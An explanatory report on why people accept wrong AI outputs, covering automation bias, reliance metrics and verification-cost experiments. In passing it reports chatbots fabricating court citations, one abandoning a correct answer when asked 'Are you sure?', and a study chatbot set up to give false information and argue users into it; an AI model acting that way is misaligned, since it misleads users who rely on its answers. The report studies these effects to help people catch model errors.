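# Overreliance on AI models that users cannot inspect, and interfaces for finding and correcting model errors

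## Users who depend on models they cannot inspect

Overreliance on AI means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers studied versions of this problem in the 1990s, when the main concern was autopilots and cockpit alarms. Chatbots have since spread the problem to a much larger group of people, who use a model at work or at home and cannot inspect it.

An office worker reviewing a supplier's contract might find a clause that bars her firm from hiring any of the supplier's staff for two years. She pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether it is enforceable. A few seconds later, the chatbot replies in four fluent paragraphs that it probably is, with some conditions, and names a court decision.

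She can check some of this. She can compare the answer's description of the clause with the clause itself. She can also search for the court decision, which is worth doing because *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) notes that systems of this kind often fabricate information, including the sources they cite. If the decision exists, she can try to read it, but whether it applies to her clause is much the same question she started with. She could pay a lawyer to answer that, but then she would have had little need for the chatbot. The time and effort a user needs to find out whether an output is right is called verification cost. For her, it ranges from a few minutes to check the citation to the price of legal advice.

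What she can't do is look at the model and see whether it is any good at contract law.

### What a model is, and what inspecting one would take

A model here is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Nobody writes these numbers by hand. *Teaching AI to learn*, from Transformer, a publication about AI, explains that they start out random and that training gradually adjusts them until the model responds to inputs in a useful way. Chatbot developers then usually adjust the weights further, often based on people's ratings of the model's answers.

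Using the model afterwards doesn't change its weights. When the office worker types her question, the program runs her text through the weights to compute a reply. Praise or complaints in the chat don't alter the weights either. Some chatbots appear to remember their users, but according to Transformer, this comes from notes in a separate database, which the model can read much as it would an attached file.

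The most literal way to inspect a model is to read its parameters. Companies that offer chatbots mostly keep these on their own servers, where users can't see them. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can open the file, but it holds millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Specialists have methods for interpreting these numbers, but can learn only a limited amount from them. According to heise online's news summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that research into how models function is still insufficient and that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency.

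A more practical way to inspect a model is to test it on known cases, which doesn't require seeing inside it. Someone with two hundred clauses on which courts have already ruled could ask the chatbot about each one and count the wrong answers. The office worker can't do this because she has only one clause and no ruling to check the answer against. She may have a general impression of the chatbot from past use, but a run of good answers about spreadsheets is weak evidence about contract law. Repeating the question doesn't settle much either, since the same input can produce different outputs.

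The remaining option is to trace the reason for a particular answer. In a program made of hand-written rules, a patient person can find the rule that produced the answer. Users of a chatbot can ask it to explain its answer, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model arrived at the answer. Questioning the answer further can make things worse. Passi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that correctly locates the Taj Mahal but, when the user asks "Are you sure?", apologizes and moves it to Australia. A user who doesn't already know where the Taj Mahal is would learn little from this exchange about which answer is right.

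### Two kinds of end user

An end user is a person who uses a model without the training or access needed to examine how it works. Most users, including the typical office worker, only receive the model's outputs.

A smaller group of users build or adapt a model without any training in machine learning. For example, an ecologist might have thousands of photographs from motion-triggered cameras. She labels a few hundred of them "fox" or "no fox", and a point-and-click tool trains a model on her labels to sort the rest. She is no better at reading parameters than the office worker, but she can recognize a fox, so she can check an output in about a second. She can also set aside some labeled photographs to test the model on, though she may not realize that she needs to. If she tests it on the same photographs she used for training, the model will look more accurate than it is.

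The ecologist can also change her model by giving it more or better examples, while the office worker can usually only get the chatbot to rewrite its answer.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Underreliance, the reverse of overreliance, is rejecting a correct output. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Passi and colleagues, who reviewed about 50 papers for Microsoft, arrange these in a grid similar to the one below.

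| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the chatbot is correct that the clause is enforceable. If the worker dismisses its answer and her firm hires the supplier's best engineer anyway, that is underreliance, and the supplier might sue. Calling a lawyer first is neither overreliance nor underreliance, because she is checking the answer before accepting or rejecting it, though checking takes time and money.

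The grid applies only when somebody knows the right answer and an output is right or wrong as a whole. Passi and colleagues point out that both conditions can fail for generated text. For example, three of the chatbot's four paragraphs might be fine while the fourth is not. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, therefore also counts accepting an incomplete output as overreliance, such as a contract summary that leaves out the penalty clause. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a still broader definition that includes handing over decisions the user should not have delegated.

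A deeper objection is that whether the grid counts reliance as appropriate depends partly on luck. Passi and colleagues take this objection from the researchers Fok and Weld, who imagine a task on which people are right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure defers to the AI in the one case in a hundred thousand where it is wrong. This counts as overreliance on the grid, although deferring was obviously sensible. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy than the outcome. They consider reliance appropriate if the user accepts outputs where the AI should be expected to do better than the user and rejects them where it should be expected to do worse.

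Passi and colleagues think this may suit generative AI better, and it does seem a fairer standard for good judgment. But it depends on knowing how accurate the model is on this type of question, and someone who can't test the model doesn't know that. Most studies grade the outcome, and from here on this report uses "overreliance" in that sense too, so a user who overrelied may still have had good reasons.

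### Automation bias

Automation bias is an older term from research on people who work with automated equipment. *Automation bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for errors that come from treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine's signal as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves.

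The errors come in two types, which Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines as follows:

- An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. The office worker asks the chatbot to list the risky clauses in her contract, the list leaves one out, and she never looks at that clause.
- A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though other information contradicts it. The chatbot's answer is that the clause binds her firm, and she acts on it although a later page of the contract cancels the clause.

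Skitka also ran an experiment to test whether having the aid causes omission errors, since people miss things without automation too. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

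The aid was silent on six of the 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without an aid. On another six events, the aid gave directives that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of participants with the aid followed all six, and only one person followed none.

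The students still did better overall with the aid than without it. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for those who didn't. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, and the two kinds of error offset about six of those. Overreliance is hard to deal with in large part because an aid can cause errors that would not otherwise happen and still be worth having, so telling people to ignore it is bad advice.

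The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but participants on average estimated about 81 or 82% for each. They still followed it into most of its mistakes, so their overreliance wasn't simply a result of overestimating the aid.

The participants were students earning course credit who had to split their attention with a joystick task, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to an office. But checking took them almost no effort because the correct reading was on the same screen, while the office worker would have to look up the correct answer in a law library.

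### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary for discussing overreliance usually comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how people use automation. They call overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse", and they attribute disuse largely to false alarms. They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people involved. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers may be partly to blame for a user's error.

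*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) added an account of trust, which it defines as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, and an operator may trust a system but still not use it, because there is no time or because switching it on is too much bother. The paper's cases of misuse include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. It illustrates disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

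Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical. Chatbot users are ordinarily in this position. Trust guides reliance well when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also consider how specific trust is, that is, whether a person trusts particular functions to different degrees or has a single feeling about the whole system. A chatbot has one text box for everything, which presumably makes it harder for users to trust its functions to different degrees.

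Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it may reflect a misunderstanding of what causes these errors. If the user relies too much, the obvious remedy is to train the user or change the procedure, but in their view such remedies don't address all the causes. The flight simulator experiment, in which people followed an aid they underrated, gives this view some support. Defining overreliance only by what happened avoids most of the problem because it leaves the cause open.

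Two literature reviews from Microsoft helped bring the term "overreliance" into AI product design. In *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) drew on about 60 papers from several fields. They observed that policymakers and practitioners keep calling for human oversight, which makes users the last defense against AI failures, but that overreliance makes it hard for users to catch those failures. Passi and colleagues (2024) extended the work to systems that generate text, images and code. They reported that a person and an AI system can perform worse together than either would alone when the person relies on the system too much or too little. In a follow-up, *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) turned the findings into design goals and warned that measures against overreliance can backfire.

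### Fixed models, correctable models and the path of an error

A user's options for dealing with an error depend a good deal on the type of model. A static deployed model has parameters that do not change while people use it. For example, nothing the office worker types changes her chatbot's parameters, though its developer may later release a new version.

In interactive machine learning, the user corrects a model's outputs and soon sees the model change. The ecologist's tool would work this way if it retrained after every few corrections and then showed her its new predictions.

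Most large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are still fixed after training. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning in these models as a matter of managing context, which roughly means choosing what text to give the model.

The sequence is the same for both types. The model produces an output, and the user decides whether to check it. If the output is wrong, she either finds the error or misses it. If she finds it, she can correct it and then see whether the correction holds.

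Suppose the office worker looks up the court decision and finds that it concerned a different kind of clause. When she points this out, the chatbot gives a revised answer that looks better. A week later, a colleague who pastes the same clause into a new conversation may well get the original answer, including the same court decision.

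## How overreliance is measured

The office worker caught a wrong answer. To measure how often people in her position miss one, researchers collect questions with known answers, show people a model's output for each, and record what they decide. The easiest result to report is accuracy, the share of questions people get right in the end. But accuracy is a poor measure of overreliance, because anyone can score well by agreeing with a good model.

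Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 contract questions correctly. One user accepts every answer and scores 90. Another corrects five of the ten mistakes but also replaces five correct answers with wrong ones. She scores 90 too, even though she caught half of the chatbot's errors and the first user caught none.

The difference shows up only if the researcher scores people separately on the questions the model got right and the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

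accuracy = (share the model gets right × person's accuracy on those) + (share the model gets wrong × person's accuracy on those)

The error-catching rate is a person's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. When the model is usually right, these questions are a small share of the total, so the rate can fall a long way without changing the person's overall accuracy much.

### A test on 3,957 items

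In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show this happening in a large test. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, some asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others covered facts and reasoning. Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help from a model. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer, so "people" below means three raters taken together.

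This table begins with four quantities defined by Shi and colleagues. The right-hand column covers raters who saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Some entries are calculated from the published figures.

| | People alone | People with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right, model wrong (share of all items) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| People wrong, model right (share of all items) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
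| People's accuracy when the model is wrong (error-catching rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People's accuracy when the model is right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3% of the items and wrong on the other 34.7%. People who worked alone, without seeing its answers, provide a baseline of 36.7% for how often people know the right answer when the model is wrong. People could therefore have corrected the model on 12.7% of all items (34.7% × 36.7%). Someone who always knew whether to trust the model or their own answer would score 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%).

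Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 percentage points lower than when they used only the better of the two sources.

With the candidate answers, overall accuracy changed by less than a point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy on the items the model got right rose by 7.3 points, but the error-catching rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People correctly answered about 280 of the roughly 1,370 items the model got wrong, compared with about 500 without help. Readers who saw only overall accuracy would conclude that the help made almost no difference.

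With the other kind of help, Gemini, Google's model, split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but this help had the same problem, because people's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

A two-point gain in accuracy is welcome to someone who just wants more right answers, but the error-catching rate matters more for someone whose job is to stop a model's mistakes. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% when they worked alone to 81.2% when they were shown candidate answers.

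Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, not causal. They recruited raters for each condition in separate rounds, and their records don't establish that assignment was random. They also sorted the items by the answers each model gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the model working alone could search the web, but the version helping raters could not. People probably did copy many of the model's errors, but these data can't show that a particular rater had the right answer and gave it up.

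Small technical choices can also distort this kind of comparison. On one dataset, the software that read the raters' answers initially discarded 25.8% of answers from people working alone, because they had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of answers from people helped by Gemini, because their interface constrained what they could type. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help until Shi and colleagues fixed the problem.

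### Answering before seeing the advice

To tell whether someone abandoned a correct answer, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing the model's advice. In the usual method, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. This method comes from research on how people take advice from other people. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used it.

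One measure built on this design is the switch fraction, how often people change their first answer to match the advice. Numerical estimates also allow a measure called the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

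Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, since an unchanged answer there could reflect either the person's own judgement or the model's influence. Four outcomes remain:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
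| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

- Relative AI reliance is the number of cases of correct reliance on the AI, divided by all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of cases of correct self-reliance, divided by all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

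Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no contract questions. The chatbot is right on 60 of them and the user is right on the other 40. She switches to the chatbot's answer on 50 of the 60 it got right, so her relative AI reliance is 50/60, or 83%. She also switches on 20 of the 40 it got wrong and keeps her own correct answer on the other 20, so her relative self-reliance is 20/40, or 50%.

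This definition of overreliance is narrower than accepting any wrong output, because it counts only cases where the person's first answer was right. It also differs from the error-catching rate, which depends on what people know as well as on whether they stick to it. If a user's first answer is right on only 40% of the questions the chatbot gets wrong, and she keeps half of those right answers, she will catch about 20% of its errors. Even if she kept all of them, she would catch only about 40%.

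Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the model's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance did not clearly differ, at 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them. Trust ratings were also nearly identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behavior.

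The study's interpretation of its low figures for relative AI reliance is questionable. It describes 29.6% as a sign of severe underreliance, but the reviews were chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of those participants saw, although its general accuracy was 86%. Rejecting advice that is no better than chance does not reduce accuracy on average, and participants were not given an accuracy figure that would have led them to expect better advice.

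Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately is still useful, since an intervention can improve one and damage the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People followed the advice more, both when it was good and when it was bad.

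A single combined score can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

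The answer-first design may change the behavior it is supposed to measure. Chatbot users don't ordinarily write down their own answer before reading the reply, and having to do so might make participants more careful. Fogliato and colleagues tested predictions of re-arrest with and without this step and found no clear difference in accuracy, though a later reanalysis questioned that conclusion.

### Following too often, or on the wrong questions

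The reanalysis was part of *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which starts from two findings that seem to conflict. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow its advice more often, but most of their individual mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The appropriate level is that of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and chooses whichever is more likely to give a good result. A person overrelies if her level is above the appropriate level and underrelies if it is below.

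They then compare four scores, illustrated here with the user who has 100 disagreements. This example assumes that the questions contain enough clues for a perfectly rational reader to tell which answer is right each time.

- The baseline is the score from always following the same source, whichever is better. Always following the chatbot gives 60.
- The benchmark is the rational reader's score, 100. She follows the chatbot on exactly 60 questions. The gap of 40 between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the two sources could add.
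- The constrained benchmark is the rational reader's score if she must follow the chatbot as often as the user does, which is 70 times. She follows it on the 60 questions it got right and on 10 it got wrong, and scores 90.
- The user's actual score is 70, because she was right to switch 50 times and right to stay put 20 times.

The drop from 100 to 90 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the chatbot too often, and is 25% of the possible gain of 40. The drop from 90 to 70 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions, and is 50% of the possible gain. Telling this user to trust the chatbot less would leave most of her loss in place, even if she followed the advice perfectly, unless she also got better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

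Guo and colleagues analyzed data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help users tell when the AI is likely to be right and when it is likely to be wrong.

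The size of the discrimination loss depends on how good the imaginary reader is assumed to be. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed the best possible reader, who could know the right answer in every case they observed. The loss therefore includes some mistakes that nobody could have avoided. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

The framework also addresses most of Fok and Weld's objection about luck. The rational reader would nearly always defer to a far more accurate AI, so a user who does the same isn't overrelying, even when the AI is wrong.

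### Signs of overreliance during use

All of these measures require knowing the right answer, and they can be taken only after the user has decided. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for earlier signs in how people use the mouse and keyboard.

In one study, 77 participants worked with a chatbot instructed to give plausible false information and defend it if challenged. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. For the ranking, the score was based on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

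A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups that went with high or low scores. They describe five patterns:

- When planning the trip, participants with high overreliance made five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance made one to three and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
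- Reading the task closely at the start, before turning to the chatbot, appeared in low-overreliance groups for the summary and the trip and never in high-overreliance ones.
- In the ranking task, participants with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item. Those with low overreliance read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.
- In the summary task, high overreliance went with quick scrolling and pasting of long passages, and low overreliance with small edits at particular places.
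- Nine participants with high overreliance on the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed a follow-up question to the chatbot.

In the last pattern, people seem to have noticed that something was off, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error. One asked it, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported arguing with it until "it convinced me."

The copying result is partly built into the overreliance score, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes the errors in it. Liu and colleagues also gave every window in a task the participant's score for the whole task, so a pattern doesn't show when an error got through. They note that the 15-minute limit on each task could have produced some of the same behavior, and that they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. A chatbot that used these signs to decide when to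 interrupt users would probably bother many people who were just in a hurry.

### Measuring before the harm appears

Ibrahim and colleagues argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that measuring overreliance should become central to how developers study and deploy language models. In practice, this would mean testing a model with people before release, as well as by itself. They don't think developers should wait for evidence of widespread harm, partly because some of the harms they worry about, such as loss of skill, build up slowly.

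One objection is that overreliance is not much of a problem, since the known harms are mostly isolated cases. One reply is that evidence is scarce partly because there are no good methods for collecting it. This is a fair reason to measure overreliance, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Another objection is that overreliance will fade as models make fewer mistakes. The reply is that the remaining mistakes will be harder to detect because the outputs will be more convincing.

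Ibrahim and colleagues also explain why existing measures fit chatbots badly. The answer-first design assumes one piece of advice and one decision, which a conversation doesn't have. The chatbot may also influence how the user frames the question as well as how she answers it. The office worker might keep two paragraphs of a reply, rewrite the third and ignore the fourth. For cases like hers, they suggest measuring how much of the output a user adopts and tracking whether she opens the sources or asks follow-up questions.

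A more ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by whether users get the outcome they wanted, since much advice has no agreed right answer. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting that outcome. This widens the range of uses that researchers can study, but a person who follows sensible career advice and still doesn't get the job would count as overreliant, even if nothing else would have worked better.

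Laboratory tasks with known answers avoid that difficulty, but they are unlike ordinary use. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Participants usually lose little by being wrong, and researchers often decide how much checking is possible. In the Shi study, the instructions for one dataset prohibited outside help, and the others that the researchers inspected didn't specify whether raters could search the web, so it is unclear how hard it was for raters to check answers.

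Errors are also far more frequent in these tasks than in normal use of a good model. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was wrong half the time, and Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. People who see errors constantly may stay more alert than people who see one a month, so users could well catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the laboratory.

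Researchers choose tasks that models often get wrong because only wrong answers can show whether people catch errors. Shi and colleagues rejected several datasets because models did too well on them, including one on hidden flaws in code, where the model scored 95.8%. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a study needs about 10,000 of its answers to include 200 errors.

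## Why users accept wrong outputs

If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a user has little reason to check any particular answer, because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. A sensible, busy person would therefore overrely on the model to some extent, and it helps to estimate how much before blaming laziness or blind trust.

### Checking as a decision with costs

As a simplification, suppose a user checks an output when:

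(chance the output is wrong) × (chance a check would reveal it) × (loss avoided) > verification cost

Suppose the office worker's chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions like hers, a wrong answer leads to 20 minutes of rework, and a check takes three minutes. If a check reveals 80% of errors, it saves her 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 minutes of rework on average, so it is worth doing. If it reveals only 20%, it saves 1.2 minutes, less time than the check takes, so she is better off skipping it. Her real position may be closer to the second case, because a quick check can confirm little more than that the court decision exists.

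Now suppose the developer releases a better model that is wrong on only 10% of these questions. Even the good check now saves just 1.6 minutes, so she stops checking. Over 1,000 questions, her checks caught 240 of the old model's 300 errors and missed 60, but she now accepts all 100 of the new model's errors.

She still saves time overall, because the total she spends on checks and rework falls from 4,200 minutes to 2,000. But if other people depend on her work, they now receive more errors than they did when the model was worse. Each decision not to check is reasonable by itself, but together these decisions mean that nobody looks for the remaining errors.

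The inequality is a simplification. The user has to guess how often the model is wrong and how reliable her check is. She may count only her own losses and ignore other people's. Checking may also lead her to reject a correct answer, or to learn something about the model that helps her next time. And people don't do this multiplication in their heads. The looser prediction worth testing is that people accept fewer wrong outputs when checking takes little time or effort and when more is at stake.

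### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of going along with the AI. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Earlier researchers had often attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

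Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the true one after a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 × 10 squares to 50 × 50. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by looking for a place where the line crossed a wall instead of solving the maze.

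The main results were:

- When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often in medium mazes than in small ones.
- In the largest mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance. It made no clear difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected it to help.
- Other participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is much more tedious to check. They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as much as people who saw no route at all.
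- In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.
- In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the last experiment, participants could give up some of their pay to get the AI's route. They gave up more for it in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted line than for written directions. They seem to have known roughly how much effort each kind of help would save them.

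These results fit the inequality, but the experiments recorded people's answers, not whether they checked. The data don't distinguish someone who tries to trace a large maze, gets lost and accepts the AI's exit from someone who never tried. Harder mazes may therefore increase overreliance by making checks fail as well as by discouraging people from checking. The bonus result is better evidence that people choose whether to check, because the mazes were equally hard at both rates of pay.

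The maze routes also made answers unusually easy to check, because a line through a wall is plainly wrong. A chatbot's reasons for a legal conclusion rarely reveal its mistakes so clearly. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are less perfect, that participants had little at stake, and that some enjoyed the mazes.

Later research mostly supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to false information from AI. They found that the more reliable reductions in overreliance came from features that make checking easier, such as cited sources. But they also found that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, while few measured whether people doubted or checked it, so researchers have often inferred a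 change in checking from a change in the final decision.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A button under the chatbot opened Google results for the question, and a browser extension logged the pages people visited. 82 people consulted a source other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none, even though the button made checking easy.

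If people decided afresh whether to check each answer, we would expect more of them to check some answers and not others. Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depended mainly on what users already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. This is a problem for the simplest version of the cost-benefit account. Many people apparently follow a fixed habit, which may be reasonable when right and wrong answers look alike.

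Checking didn't always help, either. People who visited more ordinary websites were not more accurate, although people who consulted more AI tools were. The researchers wrote most of the questions about topics on which online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A quick search could easily turn up the same mistake, which makes the second term of the inequality small.

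### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

People check an answer when they have some doubt about it, and advice from an AI can remove that doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions concerned small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text was unlikely to mention, and the AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got them wrong.

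Participants could always decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank. The table gives the share of questions they declined. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| How the AI's advice appeared | People | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
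|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from the live model | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| On request, from recorded wrong answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with a reminder of the payment at each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically, beside each question | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with it. Since the advice was nearly always wrong, these figures are close to error-catching rates. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have displaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so this is firmer evidence of causation than the comparison by Shi and colleagues.

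Unpaid participants with the AI nevertheless rated their confidence higher, at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for those without it. In the cost-benefit account, a user decides whether to check an answer based on her own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Here the wrong answer seems to have lowered that estimate. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer has little reason to spend three minutes checking it, even if it is wrong.

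Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People asked for advice less often; in the experiment with reminders, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In the three experiments with payment, accuracy among people with the AI rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16%, and from 7% to 14%. In the last two, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no evidence that it did.

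Many paid participants answered when they would have done better to decline. The payments were small, and under these rules answering earned money on average only if the chance of being right was above one half. In the experiment with confidence ratings, paid participants who had the AI got 17% right and declined 2%, for an average loss of about 6 cents a question. Paid participants without the AI lost about 1 cent. Payment barely changed the confidence of people who had the AI, which was 73.5 with payment and 75.9 without.

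### What always-wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues show that a plausible answer can make people respond when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", even if the answer is worthless. They used bad advice, which rules out the possibility that people responded because they had learned the correct answer, as they might have with good advice.

Participants never saw the model's name, and a person who uses chatbots may well expect them to know about films, so the results don't show that participants were foolish. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives, but often got the others right. Participants who expected decent answers misjudged the model in the experiment, though their expectation was not far off for chatbots in general. Fok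 and Weld judge reliance by the user's strategy rather than the outcome, and by that standard some of this reliance was defensible.

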